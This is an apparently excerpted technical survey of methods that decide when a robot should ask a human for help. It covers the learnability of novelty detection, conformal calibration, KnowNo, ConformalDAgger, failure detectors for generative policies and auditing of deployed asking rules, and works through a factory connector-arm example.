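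Even when a situation looks new, the record cannot show whether it is dangerous. Suppose every housing in the record was between 15 and 25°C when the arm pushed, and every insertion went well. Under one rule, the robot continues at any temperature. Under another, it continues between 15 and 25°C and asks for help outside that range. Both rules fit the record, but with a housing at −5°C, when the plastic might be brittle, the robot would continue under the first rule and ask for help under the second.

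If ten kinds of situation are missing from the record, there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 ways to label each of them "ask" or "continue", and all of them are consistent with the record. Averaged over all 1,024, every rule labels exactly half of the missing situations correctly. To do better, a rule needs an assumption that does not come from the record, for example that similar situations need similar treatment. Novelty scores rely on the assumption that unfamiliar situations are dangerous.

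Recognising that something is unfamiliar also requires assumptions, though it should be easier than recognising danger. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied an algorithm that is trained only on ordinary examples and must then sort a mixture of ordinary and novel ones. They call the problem learnable if, as the number of examples grows, the algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible for its family of classifiers. The same rate of improvement must hold for every combination of ordinary and novel data under consideration.

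They proved that no algorithm can do this if any combination is possible, except with trivial families of classifiers. The difficulty is that ordinary cases and hazards can produce the same readings. If a force of 14 newtons can come from a sound or a cracked housing, the best answer depends on how common cracked housings are, and an algorithm cannot learn that from ordinary examples.

Ruling out overlap still does not make learning possible for many common families of classifiers. The proof covers families with a finite *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that a family can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension normally makes learning possible, but here it doesn't if a classifier in the family can accept infinitely many inputs as ordinary. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar results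 for scores that only have to rank ordinary inputs above novel ones, so the problem is not just choosing a threshold.

### Assumptions that make novelty detectable

Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable:

- **There are finitely many possible inputs.** If ordinary and novel inputs do not overlap, a large enough standard neural network can learn to separate them. For such networks, this condition is also necessary when the only other assumption is that there is no overlap.
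- **There are finitely many possible distributions of ordinary data.** For each one, a single classifier must also do nearly as well as possible on the ordinary data and on every kind of novel data that might accompany it.
- **Novel inputs are always at least a certain distance from ordinary ones.** If the range of possible inputs is also bounded, comparing each input with its nearest neighbours in the training data can work.

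A digital camera technically meets the first condition, but this helps little in practice, because the number of possible 100 by 100 pixel greyscale images with 256 shades has about 24,000 digits. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. They leave open when a detector can recognise novel inputs that closely resemble ordinary ones. The arm would need to do this to detect most damaged housings.

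Their definition is strict because it requires one rate of improvement for every case. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) allows the number of examples needed to vary from case to case. Even then, a lack of overlap between ordinary and novel inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, because infinitely many ways of dividing the two fit any finite set of examples. This result disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

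Garov and Chaudhuri obtained positive results by adding assumptions. Their basic procedure accepts an input only if no division that fits the examples could make it novel. Suppose every hazard produces an insertion force more than 2 newtons away from any normal value. The arm can then continue when the force is within 2 newtons of a recorded normal reading and ask for help otherwise. This rule catches the missing housing, and it raises fewer false alarms as the record covers more of the normal range. But if a cracked housing gives a force of 12 newtons, the assumption is false and the rule misses the hazard. Nobody could discover that mistake from a record that contains no cracked housings.

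Detection is also learnable when there are limits on how sharply the probability of different inputs can change. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and standard tests have convenient properties like this.

### What 3,000 uneventful runs can show

The record can at least limit how common a hazard was while people collected it. If a hazard occurs in each run with probability *p*, independently of the other runs, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

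$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This approximation is called the rule of three. After 3,000 runs without a case, the hazard could still occur as often as about once in 1,000 runs. At 12 seconds per insertion, those runs take ten hours. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take 10,000 hours.

Whether one in 1,000 is low enough depends on the harm. If asking takes one minute and the operator can always prevent the harm, asking before every insertion is worthwhile when a single case is worse than losing 1,000 minutes. An injured hand is surely worse than that, so ten uneventful hours are not enough evidence for the arm to stop asking about hands.

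The runs also have to be independent. If all 3,000 housings came from three batches and cracks affect whole batches, the record contains only three independent observations. The formula then gives an upper limit of 63% of batches cracked. If the supplier changes, even that limit may not hold, because the new batches may crack at a different rate.

### Calibrating a threshold on past failures

For failures that do appear in the record, *conformal calibration* can limit the share that the arm misses. It works with any score that is meant to rise with danger:

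1. Collect 19 failures that were not used to train the score.
2. For each one, find the highest score the arm reached while there was still time to help.
3. Set the threshold at the second-lowest of these 19 values, and ask whenever the score reaches it.

If a new failure comes from the same process as the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The arm misses the failure only if its score is one of the lowest two, so the chance of a miss is at most 2/20, or 10%. In general, with *n* past failures and the threshold at the *k*-th lowest score, the chance is at most *k*/(*n* + 1).

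Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) used this reasoning in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* to tune robot warning systems. Their method assumes only that the past failures and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order. They tested it on driver alerts, using two sets of real driving data, and on robot grasping. Most tests used only about 50 unsafe examples for calibration. The share of missed dangers stayed within the limit, and the false alarm rate was often below 1%.

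The guarantee holds for any score, but a bad score causes many false alarms. If the score is unrelated to danger, a threshold that catches 90% of failures will also trigger requests in about 90% of safe situations. Setting a very low limit on missed failures also causes many false alarms when the record contains few failures. Luo and colleagues proved that for any rule based only on how scores rank, the false-alarm rate is at least 1 − (*T* + 1)ε, where *T* is the number of past failures and ε is the share of failures the rule may miss. With 19 past failures and a 1% limit on misses, false alarms would occur in at least 80% of safe situations.

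The 10% figure is also an average over the sets of 19 failures that the factory might have collected. If its 19 failures were unusually easy to detect, the threshold will be too high. Across all such sets, there is about an 8% chance that the threshold will miss more than 20% of new failures. One bad condition can also cause many misses at once. Luo and colleagues note that their guarantee may therefore be more reassuring to a single driver than to a company with a large fleet, although misses were not strongly correlated in their driving data.

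Takeovers can't simply replace the 19 failures, because calibrating on takeovers limits only the share of future takeovers that the arm misses. The factory would need failures from unsupervised runs or from a good simulator.

Nor does the guarantee cover novel hazards. Suppose 5% of future failures are of a new kind and the arm misses all of them. Its overall miss rate is then

$$0.95 \times 10\% + 0.05 \times 100\% = 14.5\%$$

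If 20% of failures are of a new kind, the arm misses 28% in total. Lowering the threshold until the arm catches every familiar failure would still miss the 5% or 20% that are new, unless the lower threshold happened to catch some of them. The 19 past failures cannot show what share of future failures will be new.

### KnowNo and unclear instructions

KnowNo, described in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), applies conformal calibration to robots that plan with a large language model. The model suggests four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, and the software keeps those above a calibrated threshold. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person to choose.

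Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the threshold is 0.30 and the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.41, both are above the threshold, so the robot asks. If the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.12, it picks up the plastic bowl without asking.

Ren and colleagues set the threshold using 400 example situations with known correct answers, which is enough for the guarantee to hold for 99% of the sets of examples they might have drawn. For tasks with several steps, they score each example by the lowest probability the model gave to any of its correct steps. A whole run then counts as one example, so the method does not require neighbouring steps to be independent.

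In a test where a real robot arm sorted toy food, the target success rate was 75%. With KnowNo, the arm completed 74% of tasks, compared with 38% without help, but it asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. Ren and colleagues also tried an older language model that tended to favour certain answer letters. Its plans still met the target, but the robot had to ask for help more often.

The guarantee requires new situations to come from the same distribution as the 400 examples. The person must also give correct help, the model's text input must describe the relevant objects, and the robot must be able to carry out the chosen step. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, the plan was right 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee also doesn't help if the object detector reports "two bowls" without mentioning that one is metal, which leaves the language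 model in the same position as an arm faced with a cracked housing.

### Adjusting to feedback during a run

A threshold calibrated in advance will not react if the green lamp changes its meaning. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, present ConformalDAgger, which adjusts the robot's uncertainty whenever a person shows it what to do. It puts a margin *q* around the robot's proposed action and checks whether the person's action falls inside. After each step, the margin changes as follows:

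$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \frac{\gamma}{p_t}\,(\text{err}_t - \alpha)\,\text{obs}_t$$

Here err is 1 if the person's action fell outside the margin and 0 otherwise, and α is the share of such errors the designers will accept. obs is 1 if the person gave feedback and 0 otherwise, *p* is the probability of feedback at that step, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. The robot asks for help when the margin becomes too wide.

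With α at 0.1, γ at 0.01 and *p* at 0.2, each error widens the margin by 0.045 and each correct prediction narrows it by 0.005. The margin therefore stays level when one prediction in ten is wrong. The share of errors, averaged over the random timing of feedback, approaches α in the long run for any sequence of situations, so the method, unlike KnowNo, doesn't need new situations to resemble old ones.

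Zhao and colleagues tested ConformalDAgger on a simulated robot moving a cup to a goal. When the simulated expert switched to a different goal, the share of steps with human input rose from about 20% to about 60%. With EnsembleDAgger, which relies on disagreement among policies, it rose only to about 30%. On a real arm wiping a whiteboard, ConformalDAgger also made more requests after the person changed from straight strokes to a zigzag. But when the researchers changed the robot's starting position instead of the expert's behaviour, the two methods performed about equally well.

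The method is therefore best suited to familiar situations that now require a different action, as with the green lamp. It still needs feedback that the robot didn't request. The researchers gave each step a 20% chance of such feedback, and on the real robot the interface prompted the person at that rate. If the arm's operator is doing other work and the arm isn't asking for help, *p* is zero and the margin never changes.

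A long-run average is also weak evidence about rare hazards. If a hand enters the fixture in one step out of 1,000, the arm could be wrong every time this happens and still have an overall error rate of 10%. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that real robot runs are finite, so the long-run guarantee may not apply to any particular run.

### Asking a mentor to avoid catastrophe

Averages are a poor guide when a single mistake can cause permanent harm. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies this problem mathematically. At each step, a learner, such as a robot, sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities over all the steps is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The learner never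 observes the probabilities, so it can learn only by asking. The aim is to do almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

To carry knowledge from one situation to another, Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*:

$$\big|\mu(x, \pi(x)) - \mu(x, \pi(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Here μ(*x*, *a*) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action *a* in situation *x*, π is the mentor's policy, and *L* limits how much reusing the mentor's answer in another situation can add to the risk of catastrophe per unit of distance. If *L* is 0.002 per millimetre, reusing the answer for a socket 3 millimetres away adds at most 0.6 percentage points to the risk.

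They proved that under this assumption, a learner whose rate of asking for help falls towards zero is still, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would.

The proof relies on many small risks adding up. Suppose situations lie on a line from 0 to 1, *L* is 1, and the line is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the robot can't use the answer in one section to infer the answer in the next. A wrong action then carries an average risk of one in 40,000. A robot that takes a million steps and asks 1,000 times has no answer for at least 9,000 sections. If it guesses wrong in half of them, it takes about 450,000 risky steps, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about one in 77,000.

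They also proved that if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn by standard methods, both the extra risk and the rate of asking can fall towards zero. One version requires a family with a finite VC dimension and situations that are not too concentrated in any small region. Their algorithm gives more weight to policies that agree with the mentor's past answers. It asks at random with a fixed probability, and also whenever the mentor has not already recommended the action it is considering in a similar enough situation.

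The theorem describes what happens over very long periods, and the learner may ask for help often before it has run that long. The car in the HG-DAgger tests received seven numbers as input. With seven inputs and a million steps, the settings used in the proof make the learner ask at random on about 63% of steps. Halving that share would take about a billion times as many steps.

The assumptions also exclude some of the arm's hazards. The theory can cover a hand or a missing housing if the similarity measure places them far from ordinary insertions. But a cracked housing that gives the same readings as a sound one is at distance zero from it, so local generalization implies that the mentor's answer for the sound housing is just as safe for the cracked one. This is false if the arm should push a sound housing but an operator who can see the crack would stop. The theory also assumes that the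 mentor's policy never changes. If the green lamp's meaning changes to "clamp open", the operator's earlier answers become wrong, but the learner would still treat them as reliable because the situation looks the same.

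## Testing an asking rule on hazards held out of its record

To test its asking rule, a factory can take a hazard that operators have already dealt with, delete every trace of it from the record, train the rule on the rest, and check whether the rule makes the robot ask for help in the deleted cases. The deleted hazard stands in for one that nobody has thought of, which the factory cannot test directly.

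### Removing one kind of hazard at a time

The test has five steps:

1. Sort the recorded interventions by cause, such as a tilted connector, a jammed connector or a stray object in the fixture.
2. Remove every run that involved one of these causes, and retrain on what remains.
3. Using ordinary runs kept out of training, set the threshold so that the rule raises a false alarm in a fixed share of them, say 5%.
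4. Play the removed runs through the rule up to the moment of the takeover. Count the runs in which it makes no request, and measure how much warning it gives in the others.
5. Put the runs back, remove the next cause and repeat.

The learned rule should be compared with a rule that uses only a novelty score and one that asks for help at random. Testing all three in the same way, at the same false-alarm rate, would show whether learning from the intervention record helped.

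The interventions have to be sorted by cause. A connector tilted to the left and one tilted to the right are the same hazard, so holding out only the left tilts would make the test too easy. This is one reason to have operators log why they took over.

Removing only the "help needed" labels would be worse than removing nothing, because the frames with a stray object would stay in the training data marked "fine" and train the rule not to ask about stray objects. The robot policy and any image encoder also need retraining without those frames. Otherwise the policy's networks will disagree less about stray objects than about a hazard absent from their training data, and the test will understate how well disagreement detects new hazards. An encoder trained on stray objects can make the test overstate this instead, by preserving details that it would otherwise drop.

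A hazard held out of the record can also influence the rule if it is used to choose the rule's settings. Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, built a detector that compares a robot's camera image with images from normal runs. They chose the threshold that worked best on a set of labelled anomalies, so a test on those kinds of anomaly would not be a held-out test. They point out that they could have set the threshold using normal images alone.

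Suppose the connector arm's record contains 40 runs in which an operator removed a stray object from the fixture. After being retrained without those runs, the rule requests help in 28 of them, or 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 82%. Narrowing that interval to 5 percentage points either way would take about 320 such runs. Random requests in 5% of runs would catch about two of the 40, so the rule is clearly responding to something about stray objects.

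The comparison with novelty is harder to settle. If the novelty score alone catches 22 of the 40, the full rule catches six more, but only the runs where the two disagree help show which is better. If they disagree on ten runs and the full rule catches the hazard in eight of them, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time even if the two were equally good.

Some of the 28 requests may also come too late. If the operator needs a second to respond and eight of the requests left less time than that, only 20 of the 40 cases had a useful request, and the interval drops to between 35% and 65%. These figures are rough because operators' response times vary.

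The interval covers only further stray objects. Suppose the factory removes four kinds of hazard from the record in turn, and the rule catches 90%, 85%, 70% and 5% of them. The average of 62.5% would be a poor guide to the next new hazard, and the factory should investigate the lowest figure. The rule would catch about 5% of hairline cracks that leave the readings unchanged, the same as its false-alarm rate. Since the record contains only hazards that somebody noticed, the factory should also stage others, for example with a rubber hand, an empty fixture or housings cracked on purpose.

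None of the studies covered here held out a whole kind of hazard when testing a predictor trained on takeovers. Sa and colleagues held out runs by the same sandwich-making robot, and Wang and colleagues held out drivers. The closest evidence was unplanned. In *Trial without Error*, a classifier trained on human decisions failed when a familiar enemy appeared in an unfamiliar corner of the screen. Tests of other asking rules don't show how a rule handles a held-out hazard either, because ThriftyDAgger's ablations removed a score and ARMADA's unseen scene tested how well the robots folded towels. The closest systematic evidence comes from methods that learn without takeovers.

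### YRC-Bench and the surprising strength of random requests

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 methods for deciding when to ask for help, training more than 2,600 asking rules. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench (Yield and Request Control), has 19 environments: three grid worlds, 11 video games and five simulated tasks for a robot arm. In each environment, a policy called the novice first masters a set of training tasks. It then faces changed conditions, such as larger mazes, harder game levels or blocks in new colours. An expert is now available, and at every step the asking rule gives control to either the novice or the expert.

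Developers must produce the rule before the conditions change, using only the novice and the training tasks. They have no access to the expert or to any record of interventions, so the benchmark does not directly test rules that learn from takeovers. The experts are also simulated. For the mazes and games they are policies trained on the changed tasks, and for the robot arm they are hand-written programs.

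Each step of expert control subtracts from the score a fraction α of the reward the expert earns in an average step. If the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps and α is 0.5, each expert step subtracts 0.05 points, and leaving the whole task to the expert scores 5. Danesh and colleagues combined the scores over a range of values of α, so a method had to do well under both small and large penalties.

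Choosing a threshold is difficult without seeing the changed conditions, so the developers rehearsed the choice. They trained a weakened novice on a few of the training tasks, so that it struggled with the others. In the rehearsal, the weakened novice took the novice's place and the proper novice acted as the expert. The developers then kept the setting that scored best. The weakened novice had to score at most half as much as the proper novice on the training tasks, and at most five times what the proper novice scored under the changed conditions.

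A factory could do something similar by training a second policy for the connector arm on a tenth of the demonstrations and using the current policy in place of the operator. This would produce many problems with little effort. But the problems would come from too little training, so they would help the factory set a threshold for clumsy insertions and be of little use for detecting a hand in the fixture.

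No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Methods tuned by rehearsal collectively did better than the others in 14 of them. Asking at random, with only the probability tuned, beat more elaborate methods in several environments. One of the four most successful methods needed no tuning, so it was either always asking, never asking or tossing a coin at each step.

Random asking probably did so well because the conditions changed throughout each task. If the novice is struggling most of the time, help is useful at almost any moment. But the connector arm's hazards are rare, so random requests would mostly interrupt good insertions. The result is still a good reason to include random asking in any test, because without that comparison several sophisticated methods would have seemed to perform reasonably well.

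Danesh and colleagues also trained rules by reinforcement learning with full access to the expert and the changed conditions. These oracle rules did much better than the ordinary methods in 10 of the 19 environments. Giving the ordinary methods their best-scoring settings helped little, except in two of the games. The main weakness was therefore in the rules themselves. Most applied a threshold to a single score, such as the novice's confidence, and no threshold made this a good rule. However, the oracle gains show what is possible with experience of the new conditions, which a robot meeting a novel hazard does not have.

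In 10 of the 19 environments, simple confidence measures clearly beat Deep SVDD, a learned novelty detector that maps familiar inputs close together and flags inputs that land far from them. In 15 of the 19, oracle rules that received the raw observations did better than those that received only the novice's internal features or its action probabilities. A policy that has learned only to act may not contain much usable information about when it needs help. This is a reason to give the connector arm's asking rule direct access to the camera image.

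The rehearsal method's results somewhat overstate how well it works, because Danesh and colleagues excluded environments where they could not weaken the novice to the right level, and they had found that the method worked poorly in many of those. They also acknowledge that simulated experts don't vary as people do, and that the burden of real help changes with the circumstances.

### Deferral with blurred and noisy images

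Learned deferral can work poorly when conditions change, even for a single yes-or-no decision. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, studied classifiers that check photographs of the back of the eye for glaucoma, a disease that gradually damages the eye's nerve fibres. About 3% of the roughly 101,000 photographs showed the disease. They compared two methods that learned when to defer with five that deferred when the classifier's estimated uncertainty passed a threshold.

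The evaluation measured accuracy on the images each system kept for itself, giving healthy and diseased eyes equal weight. If a system defers the images it would have got wrong, this accuracy should rise as it defers more. On ordinary images, the accuracy of both learned methods rose at first, but one method's began to fall after it had deferred about 15% of images and the other's after about 40%.

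One of them had learned to defer mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. This might be tolerable in a clinic, where a doctor should see the likely cases anyway. But the system still classifies the glaucoma cases that it fails to recognise, which would explain the fall in accuracy.

Wundram and Baumgartner then blurred the test images or added random noise. Blurring made little difference. With noise, the method that favoured glaucoma images got worse at every rate of deferral, which means it was deferring images it would have classified correctly and keeping images it misclassified. The other learned method became erratic, and lowering the penalty for deferral sometimes made it defer less.

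The best results came from SWAG, an uncertainty method that tracks how a network's weights move during training, draws ten plausible networks from the range the weights cover, and measures how much their answers differ. But not every uncertainty method was reliable. MC dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the answer changes, got worse the more it deferred, even on ordinary images.

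One of the learned methods used a loss with realizable consistency, but that property applies only to cases from the training distribution and does not protect against noise that was absent from it. Learned deferral's main strength is that it can account for how often the doctor would be right, but neither loss did this, so the study tested only how well each method spotted the classifier's own mistakes. The study covered two learned methods and one set of photographs, so it shows that learned deferral can fail in this way but not how often it does.

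Wundram and Baumgartner ended the most relevant test for novel hazards early. They tried photographs from a camera that was not in the training data, but none of the classifiers reached acceptable accuracy, and they judged that testing deferral would be meaningless. But a system most needs to defer when its classifier is inaccurate. It would be working correctly if it recognised the new images as unfamiliar and sent them all to a doctor, as Gao and colleagues' novelty test did with photographs of house numbers. The study doesn't show whether any of the seven methods would have done so.

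A newer method seems at first to contradict these results. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, report good performance despite several kinds of corruption. Their method gives each case two weights, one that is high where the model does well and one that is high where the expert does well. The system defers when

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\ell_{\text{model}}/\gamma}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\ell_{\text{expert}}/\gamma}\big]} \le \tau$$

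where each ℓ is the loss from an answer, γ sets how sharply the weights fall as the loss rises, and τ is a threshold. (The full formula also scales each weight by a constant, which only changes the value of τ.)

For the camera that sorts connectors, the model was right with probability 0.70 and the inspector with probability 0.85. If a mistake has a loss of 1 and γ is 0.5, a wrong answer has a weight of *e*<sup>−2</sup>, or about 0.14, and a right one has a weight of 1. The average weights are 0.74 for the model and 0.87 for the inspector, so their ratio is 0.85. When glare lowers the inspector's probability of being right to 0.75, the ratio rises to 0.94. With τ at 0.9, the system correctly defers only in the first case.

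In practice nobody knows these averages for a new case, so Soen and colleagues train a small network to tell the two weightings apart. The original model stays frozen. Developers can change how often the system defers by moving the threshold, without retraining.

In the corrupted settings, the paper's method generally ranked first or second among those tested. The method that scores cases +1, 0 or −1 according to who was right beat it in two settings but failed badly in a third.

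The corruptions, however, affected only the data used to train the classifiers. Soen and colleagues flipped some labels, made some categories rare, or gave the expert, another neural network, few examples outside its specialty. The deferral rule learned from clean data and was tested on clean data. The results therefore show that the rule can cope with a flawed model or expert when it has good examples of their mistakes. Wundram and Baumgartner changed the images after training, which is much closer to a robot meeting a new hazard.

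### Failure detectors for generative robot policies

Tests on robots come closer to the connector arm's problem. Several recent failure detectors monitor policies that generate actions by diffusion or similar methods. Most learn only from successful runs, so they have no examples of any hazard and every failure is new. The tests differ in how unfamiliar their conditions were.

These policies plan several actions ahead and replan before they have finished, so consecutive plans overlap. Sentinel, which Agia describes, samples many plans at each step and compares the parts that overlap with the previous step's plans. If one step's plans move the arm left and the next step's move it right, the difference is large. Sentinel adds up these differences over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a level that 95% of successful runs stayed below. A vision-language model also checks the video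 for signs that the robot is making no progress.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, a framework for testing different scores for detecting failures. The most consistent score comes from a model that learns to turn familiar observations into ordinary random noise, so an unfamiliar observation should come out as unusually large noise. The alarm threshold varies with the stage of the run.

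*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, which raises an alarm only if two scores are both high over a short period. One measures how unfamiliar the observations are. The other measures how scattered the policy's possible actions are, and is designed not to rise just because there are several good routes to choose from.

*PATCH* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) identifies the region of the camera image that the arm is about to move through and predicts how it should look. It discounts changes that the arm itself causes and raises an alarm if something unexplained stays in that region.

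The exception is *SAFE* (2025), which describes a detector trained on both failed and successful runs. The detector learns which patterns in the internal features of a vision-language-action policy accompany failure across many tasks.

| Detector | What was new in the test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Starting position of a chair (real robot) | Flagged 10 of 10 failures, after 9.6 seconds on average, and 1 of 10 successes |
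| FAIL-Detect | A camera that moved mid-run (simulated); a crumpled towel with a stray spatula, or a towel in a new colour (real) | Average balanced accuracy of the best scores, including familiar conditions: about 76% simulated, 74% real |
| FIPER | Sizes, shapes and positions of objects | Flagged 91% of failures, on average 30% of the way into the allotted time, and 35% of successes |
| PATCH | Obstacles in the arm's path | Flagged 97% of lasting obstructions and 4% to 7% of events it should ignore |
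| *SAFE* | Whole tasks (simulated) | Ranked a failure above a success 78% of the time, against 81% on familiar tasks |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes left alone, so guessing scores 50%.

Sentinel and FIPER were tested only on new versions of familiar objects and layouts. The moved camera and stray spatula in the FAIL-Detect tests were new kinds of disturbance, as were the obstacles in the PATCH tests. *SAFE* held out whole tasks, but the failures it illustrates on them were familiar, such as missed grasps and imprecise insertions. That is encouraging for an arm that will soon handle a new model of connector, but less so for one that will soon encounter a coworker's hand.

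Detectors that measured only novelty did badly in several of these studies. In a simulated box-closing task with boxes of unfamiliar sizes, the policy succeeded 41% of the time. Three detectors that compared images with familiar ones flagged every failure and every success, whereas Sentinel's comparison of successive plans flagged 99% of the failures and 7% of the successes. When Zhou and colleagues tested the clustering method that Sirius-Fleet uses to measure novelty, it flagged 99% of lasting obstructions, but also 78% of cases where harmless clutter lay outside the arm's path.

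FAIL-Detect had a related problem on real robots. When Xu and colleagues set the threshold using familiar runs, most of the scores gave too many alarms under the new conditions, and some flagged nearly every run. They suggest that some of the flagged successes were slow and jerky enough to justify an alarm. Thresholds set on successful runs from the new conditions worked better, but a factory has no such runs for a hazard it hasn't encountered. They also noticed that the learned scores sometimes relied on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, more than on the camera image. Such a score could miss a hand even when the camera shows it clearly.

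FIPER reduces false alarms by requiring both scores to be high, but this means it can miss failures. If the policy's confidence in continuing to push stays high, the action score stays low and FIPER raises no alarm, however strange the scene looks. When Römer and colleagues let either score trigger the alarm, it flagged every failure but also 95% of successes.

In tests designed to produce mostly confident failures, Sentinel's comparison of successive plans caught only 44% of the failures. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93% but also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. The model took an average of 14 seconds to answer, longer than the connector arm's whole insertion. Zhou and colleagues measured about 3 seconds for a similar monitor in 2026, but even that answer could arrive after contact. Agia also notes that Sentinel is meant to detect failures as they occur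 rather than predict them, so its detection times don't show how far ahead it could warn of a failure. Sentinel caught all 10 failures in the real-robot test, but with so few failures, its true miss rate could still be as high as about a quarter.

The false-alarm rates also make the detectors hard to compare. With a more cautious type of threshold, FIPER flagged 72% of failures and 16% of successes, and it raised the alarm later, 47% of the way into the allotted time. Neither version is better in general, so the held-out test fixes the false-alarm rate first. At FIPER's 35% false-alarm rate, random requests would catch about 35% of failures. Römer and colleagues also chose the type of threshold and the length of the scoring period using results from the same five tasks, so FIPER would probably perform somewhat worse on a new task.

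*SAFE* gives the clearest example of how testing on held-out tasks can affect the choice of method. On familiar tasks, the two versions of its method ranked failures above successes 81% and 82% of the time, and a simple measure of distance from past successes and failures scored 80%. On held-out tasks, the two versions fell only to 78% and 77%, but the distance measure fell to 67%. In one set of simulated tasks, the distance measure fell from 88% to 53%, little better than guessing. A developer who tested only on familiar tasks would have had little reason to prefer either version to the distance measure.

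PATCH comes closest to the held-out test because it learned from normal runs, without labelled disturbances, and was then tested on obstacles. Zhou and colleagues also ran a monitor modelled on FIPER on the same 400 short recordings. It caught 86% of lasting obstructions but gave false alarms for 26% of harmless clutter and 39% of brief obstructions, compared with 4% and 7% for PATCH. In live trials with 20 disturbances, PATCH signalled correctly in 18 and the FIPER-style monitor in 16. In another live run, PATCH responded when someone knocked over a rack and left the arm with nowhere to put a cup, a situation much like the connector arm's missing housing.

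The test favours PATCH, though, because it defined a true hazard as a lasting change in the arm's path, which is what PATCH measures. PATCH ignored about 93% of brief obstructions, such as a towel or a hand entering the workspace and leaving again, and the benchmark counted this as a success. For the connector arm, a hand that enters the fixture for a second is a hazard, so the same result would mean missing about 93% of these hazards.

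## Deploying the rule and updating its record

Once an asking rule has passed its tests, operators can do other work and wait for requests. After that, the record stops gaining takeovers that operators start on their own, because they are no longer watching the robot.

### How a rule hides its own misses

Suppose that in the last week operators watched the connector arm constantly, they took over 100 times, and the asking rule would have requested help in time in 80 of those cases. The next week, the same 100 problems occur, but people see only the 80 that the arm asks about. A few of the other 20 may end in a broken housing that somebody logs. The rest are recorded as ordinary running, so the rule appears to catch nearly every problem.

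Retraining on the record makes this worse, because most of the missed problems are now recorded as examples of when not to ask. If each round of retraining made the rule miss a fifth of the problems it previously caught, it would catch 64 and then 51 of the original 100, while still scoring close to perfect on its own record. The number of requests would also fall, just as it would if the policy were improving.

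With both Sirius monitors, a person watches one full round, and later rounds rely on the monitor's requests. Liu and colleagues retrained the first monitor on data from every round, so its training data still included the takeovers from the fully watched round, which no request had prompted. For Sirius-Fleet, however, they fine-tuned the failure classifier on labels from the latest round only. By the third round, those labels all came from times when the monitor had already asked someone to watch.

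The novelty threshold in Sirius-Fleet also loosens as people intervene less, so a missed hazard makes the robot appear more skilled. The formula limits this effect. If a robot could handle half its steps but appeared to handle 80%, the share of ordinary states that trigger a request would fall from about 8.4% to 6.2%, and it could never drop below 5.5%. The robots and operators together succeeded more than 95% of the time, so the monitor can't have missed many hazards that made the task fail. A hazard that doesn't stop the task from being completed, such as a pinched finger, would not affect that success rate.

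Both studies also report a score called the return on human effort. For a single robot it is

$$\frac{\text{success rate}}{1 + H/T}$$

where *H* is the number of interventions and *T* is the number of time steps. A rule that leads to success 98% of the time with *H*/*T* at 0.10 scores 0.89. One that succeeds 93% of the time with *H*/*T* at 0.01 scores 0.92, although it fails more than three times as often. A factory that chose between updates on this score alone could easily pick the rule that asks too little.

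### Auditing the runs without a request

To remedy this, an operator keeps watching a random 5% of runs from beginning to end, ready to take over. A computer picks these runs before they start. The calculation excludes runs in which the arm asks for help, since the record already covers them.

Say the arm does 10,000 insertions in a week and asks for help in 200 of them, 150 of which really needed it. Of the other 9,800, operators watch 490, which takes 98 minutes, and they take over three times. Each watched run stands for 20, so the estimated number of such moments is

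$$\frac{3}{0.05} = 60$$

The rule caught about 150 of 210 problems, or 71%. About 57 of the problems happened with nobody watching. An estimate based only on the rule's own requests for help would have been 100%.

Three takeovers are too few for a precise estimate, however. If takeovers are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number in the sample is 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to about 12 to 175 missed moments a week. The share of problems caught could be anywhere from 46% to 93%. Estimating the weekly total to within 25% would take about 60 audit takeovers, or 20 weeks at this rate. Even a week with no audit takeovers would be compatible with up to 60 missed moments.

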